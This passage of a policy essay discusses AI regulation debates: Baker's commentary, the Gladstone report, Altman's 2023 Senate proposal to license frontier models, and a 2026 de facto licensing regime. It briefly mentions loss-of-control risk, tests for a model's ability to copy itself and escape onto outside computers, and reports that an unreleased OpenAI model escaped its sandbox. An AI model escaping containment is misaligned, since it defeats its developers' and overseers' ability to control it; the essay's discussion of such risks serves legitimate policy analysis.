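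The claim is more convincing when applied to money and staff. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes the federal agencies that were carrying out President Biden's 2023 order on AI as typically underfunded, and an official testing a model for weapons skills cannot spend the same hour on consumer fraud. But the article's remedy, more technical expertise for regulators, suits both camps because regulators need it whichever harm they are trying to prevent.

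Baker had little patience with the argument that extinction is a distraction. In April 2024 he wrote that much of the dismissal of existential risk was ideological, "driven by fear that talking about the end of the world" would distract people from the "dire danger of face recognition." This may explain why some critics made the argument, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

### The Gladstone report

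Baker wrote those lines to introduce episode 499, of April 2, 2024. He recommended a report by Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees, as a "useful antidote," and David Kris summarized it on the air. The State Department had commissioned the report in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The first page of the 247-page report stated that its views were not the government's.

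*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the report's executive summary, described the dangers of weaponization, including the theft of American models for use against the United States, and loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that it escapes every effort to contain it. According to the report, competition among the leading laboratories made both dangers worse by pushing them to invest in capability at the expense of safety and security. The report defined "catastrophic risks" to include extinction, so a reader can accept its case on stolen models or engineered weapons without accepting that AI could end humanity.

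The plan had five parts:

- interim safeguards, including export controls and a government observatory to track advanced AI
- contingency plans and a system of warning signs for AI emergencies
- federal money for safety research and standards
- a new agency with power to license AI development, along with criminal and civil liability
- international law, with an agency to verify compliance and controls on the supply of advanced chips

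The full report was more drastic than the summary suggests. According to TIME, it recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and gave as an example a limit just above what GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had used. Developers would need permission to train models above a lower limit. The report also recommended that the government urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models (the numbers needed to run a copy), with jail as a possible penalty. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at CSIS, thought the cap on training was "extremely unlikely" to become US policy without an outside shock.

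According to the notes at The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker found the account of the danger "more persuasive than the report's prescriptions for avoiding disaster through regulation." Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, agreed with most of that account but thought it would fail to convince an informed skeptic, because it mainly stated the standard case and did little to argue for it. It was therefore unlikely to persuade someone like MacCarthy, who had already heard that case and rejected it.

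The proposed limits also had a technical weakness. One of the report's contributors replied to Mowshowitz that the numbers were only illustrations. But any fixed limit lets through more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. The report acknowledged this and raised the possibility of blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient. That would severely restrict science, and the report conceded that it might be unworkable.

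Baker did not explain which prescriptions he rejected. His objection to regulation barely applies to the research money or the contingency plans, which restrict nobody. If he found the argument for the danger persuasive, he also needed to offer his own response. In 2010 he had been willing to make biotech companies meet a safety standard before getting patents, but in 2024 he proposed nothing comparable for AI.

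## Sam Altman's testimony and the idea of licensing AI

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. His proposal, the best-known plan for regulating advanced AI, would have applied to his own company. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter. The hearing ran for nearly three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023).

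### What Altman proposed

Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), gives his answer in three parts. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. It would apply safety standards in the form of tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results.

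Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, rather than for what models could do in 2023. He also rejected the pause letter's "calendar-clock pause," because he did not know what the laboratories would do when the six months ended. Under his plan, a developer would wait until a model passed its tests, however long that took.

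Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the most enthusiastic senator. He pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and he wanted an agency that could put an AI company out of business by revoking its license. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" needed an agency to do so. The law firm Pillsbury also listed the Democrats Richard Durbin and Cory Booker as supporters.

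Other senators had doubts about licensing. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had spent most of his career in law enforcement, and he warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without money and expertise. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, thought the companies would end up controlling the agency that was supposed to oversee them. He preferred to let people sue if AI harmed them.

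Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so general-purpose models are hard to sort by use. In September, according to The Cyberlaw Podcast, MacCarthy showed that whether one body or several regulate AI could profoundly affect the kind of regulation it gets.

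### How a license would work

Altman did not set out a procedure, but his answers imply one:

1. Congress or the agency sets a threshold that separates frontier models from the rest.
2. A developer that plans to cross the threshold applies for a license before training.
3. The finished model goes through the tests for dangerous abilities.
4. Outside auditors check the results, and the agency decides whether the developer may release the model.
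5. The agency watches the model in use and can suspend or revoke the license.

On October 31, 2023, Nick Weaver described on the show a real example of the last step. California's motor vehicle department had immediately suspended Cruise's robotaxi permit after a serious accident that the company handled poorly. Suspension works for a robotaxi because the company can take its cars off the road. It would also work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

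The hardest problem is where to set the threshold for licensing. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, though regulators would have to adjust the figure as methods became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents or to "persuade, manipulate, influence" people's behavior or beliefs.

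A developer can estimate the computing power a model will need before training starts, so a regulator can demand an application in advance. Capability is closer to what matters, but nobody can measure it before the model exists. A capability threshold can therefore control release but not training, and Altman wanted to license both. This matters if a model can do harm during development, as OpenAI learned when an unreleased model escaped its sandbox in August 2026. A sensible compromise would use computing power to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what developers may do with them.

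Persuasiveness would be a poor threshold for licensing. Marcus told the senators about research in which opinionated language models had changed users' views, so some 2023 models might already have met it. An agency that judged whether a model was too persuasive would also have to examine the model's opinions, and Baker's complaints about AI safety were mostly about that kind of supervision. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would be much narrower.

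Outside developers can also add to a model's abilities after its release. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, a program built a few weeks after OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. Auto-GPT gave a language model access to the internet and source code. A regulator that had examined only the original model would have missed the new risk.

### "Sam Altman-Fried"

The panel discussed the testimony on May 23. In the episode notes, Baker wrote that he had teased Altman for his "relentless embrace of regulation" and compared him to "another Sam" with a similar approach to Washington. This was a reference to Sam Bankman-Fried, who had lobbied for cryptocurrency regulation before his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Baker was joking about Altman's style of lobbying and did not accuse him of fraud.

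Sharma thought it more accurate to say that Altman had done the opposite of everything Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had done in past testimony. The hearing record supports her, at least on Altman's manner. When Durbin said he was unhappy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman answered, "Me, either." He told Ossoff that he "couldn't agree more" about protecting children. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* also noted a marked contrast with earlier technology executives. Sharma's description is compatible with Baker's, because an executive who has watched others fight Congress and lose may decide to agree with it instead.

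Sharma and Meghji then discussed the proposed agency, safety standards and audits. Baker did not record what either thought of the proposals.

Baker mocked Blumenthal for panicking that "Europe is ahead of us" in "industry-killing regulation," and made the senator the subject of a cartoon. The quotation is accurate but omits the context. Blumenthal had just mentioned the European Parliament's work on an AI law, but the sentence Baker quoted begins "On social media," so the senator was conceding Europe's lead there rather than on AI. Baker was right about Blumenthal's ambition, since the senator went on to say that the United States needed to be in the lead.

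### Who benefits from the rules

A more serious version of Baker's suspicion came up on May 31, after the heads of Microsoft and Google had also called for regulation. In *When AI Poses an Existential Risk to Your Law License*, Baker (2023) described a policy paper by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as thoughtful. He also reported the point, made by panelists Jeffery Atik and Richard Stiennon, that Smith was, as usual, "advocating for a process that Microsoft could master pretty easily."

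Their point applies to licensing because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer needs lawyers, a testing team and an outside auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Microsoft can spread that cost over its large revenue, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for approval. Large companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology well enough to write the standards. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the new rules, Altman offered to send recommendations.

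Altman and Marcus both acknowledged at the hearing that regulation could shut out smaller companies. Marcus warned of rules that achieve nothing except to "keep out the little players." Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that regulators should leave room for start-ups and open-source projects. A high threshold for licensing would largely achieve this, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a safety review.

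A rule that favors incumbents can still reduce risk. Nuclear plant licensing keeps small firms out of the business, and few people would abolish it for that reason. Altman told Booker there was even some benefit in having only a few companies at the leading edge, since the government would have fewer to watch. Licensing would be working if Microsoft found the process easy because its models were safe enough to pass a demanding test, but if the company had helped write a lax test, the rule would reduce competition without making the public safer.

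Altman's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. When he next testified before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow America's AI efforts, Fortune (2025) reported. That hearing was about beating China, and most of the lawmakers were friendly. He may have changed his mind, or he may have adjusted his message to his audience, as Baker's joke implied. But if he had wanted licensing only to shut out rivals, he would have had good reason to keep asking for it.

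Hawley's lawsuits would avoid the problem of a captured agency. In October 2023, Chessie Lockhart told the show about an article in which Sharma admitted some fondness for a similar approach in cybersecurity, product liability suits over security failures. The injured person in such a suit generally has to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful, but courts usually act after the harm. Lawsuits are therefore a better answer to bad medical advice from a chatbot than to the dangers Altman wanted licenses to address.

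### From Schumer's plan to Biden's order

On June 28, 2023, the panel discussed Schumer's plan to produce a bipartisan AI regulation program within months. Lawfare's *Sen. Schumer Tackles AI Regulation* records that panelist Jordan Schneider admired the project and that Baker was more skeptical. Baker also reused his joke about Blumenthal on Senator Mark Warner, writing that anyone who complained that Europe or China was ahead in regulating AI "doesn't quite understand the race we're running."

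The White House got quicker results by asking AI companies for promises. In his July 26 notes, *AI Leaders Bring Washington a Bag of Promises*, Baker (2023) wrote that he and Gus Hurwitz had gone through the companies' voluntary commitments and found some empty and others substantive. He did not say which. The phrase "bag of promises" was Hurwitz's.

The same episode showed why officials might settle for promises, which they can obtain without a statute but cannot enforce as they could the conditions of a license. Hurwitz doubted that Congress had authorized two agencies' new cybersecurity programs, one for household devices and the other for water systems. The water program had collapsed by mid-October. Stiennon pointed out that the federal cybersecurity agency had won concessions from Microsoft without claiming any authority over it.

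In September, Schumer held closed-door sessions to teach legislators about AI. Meghji suspected that the legislators would struggle to agree on a law. Jim Dempsey saw more room for agreement, though he was not optimistic that anything would pass. He pointed to a framework from Blumenthal and Hawley that would require developers to register their models and submit to audits overseen by a new agency. The framework would also deny AI companies the kind of immunity internet platforms have for their users' posts. Hawley had doubted in May that an agency could stay independent, but by September he was backing one, along with the liability he preferred. A month later, another panelist said the Senate was splitting badly over AI.

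President Biden acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on AI. The show first covered it on October 31. According to the notes for that episode, the order "may or may not actually have real impact." After studying the details, Dempsey said on November 7 that the order was surprisingly regulatory and that he expected a flood of detailed rules from it. Baker and others made fun of the accompanying guidance for federal agencies, but Dempsey insisted that it would significantly affect government AI contracts. A large group of countries had also just issued a declaration on AI principles at Bletchley Park in England. It was nonbinding and had little substance, and Dempsey was less willing to defend it.

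Baker was right to doubt Schumer's timetable, since Congress passed no such program. Dempsey may have been right about the order's ambition, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Licensing in 2026

As late as March 2026, the Trump administration favored light regulation and wanted Congress to override state rules on AI development, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026).

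Under the procedure described in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer may then ask whether its unreleased model qualifies, let officials examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access. The order states explicitly that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

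The program soon looked less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing three years earlier, called this "bad news" when he announced it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that his company did not think such a process should become the "long-term default." On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a few approved organizations, according to Stratfor. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch in July.

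The government disputes that this is licensing. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to a report reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials completed the detailed framework in August, but they did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in *Lawfare*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was still unclear which models it covered. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, so the two are not independent judgments. However, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the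 same conclusion in June. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, regardless of the order's wording.

Like Altman's proposal, the arrangement applies to the most capable models, relies on tests for a dangerous ability, and allows the government to hold back a release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the new benchmark as something a workable mandatory system would need, and the benchmark may help with the threshold problem. But it covers only cyber capabilities, while Altman also wanted tests for self-replication and biological weapons. He also wanted a dedicated agency and independent audits, neither of which appears in the known parts of the 2026 process. That process begins when a model is nearly ready for release, whereas Altman would have licensed development too.

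The biggest difference is that Altman asked Congress for a system with stated standards, and the administration built one without a statute and kept the rules secret. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other, or demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release. It does not say that either has happened. In 2023 Baker feared that "safety" would become an excuse to impose left-wing values on AI, and the center now fears the same kind of pressure from the right. Either fear is a reason for Congress to put the rules in a statute. Some companies might welcome one, since even Microsoft would have trouble mastering a process that officials can change in private. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry were yearning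 for regulation like Biden's.

In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) urged Congress on December 2 to act decisively and not leave the matter to the states. By then legislators had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress described as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The center wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and suggests the president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose any restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Altman's answer to Kennedy included outside audits of the developers but no comparable check on the agency.
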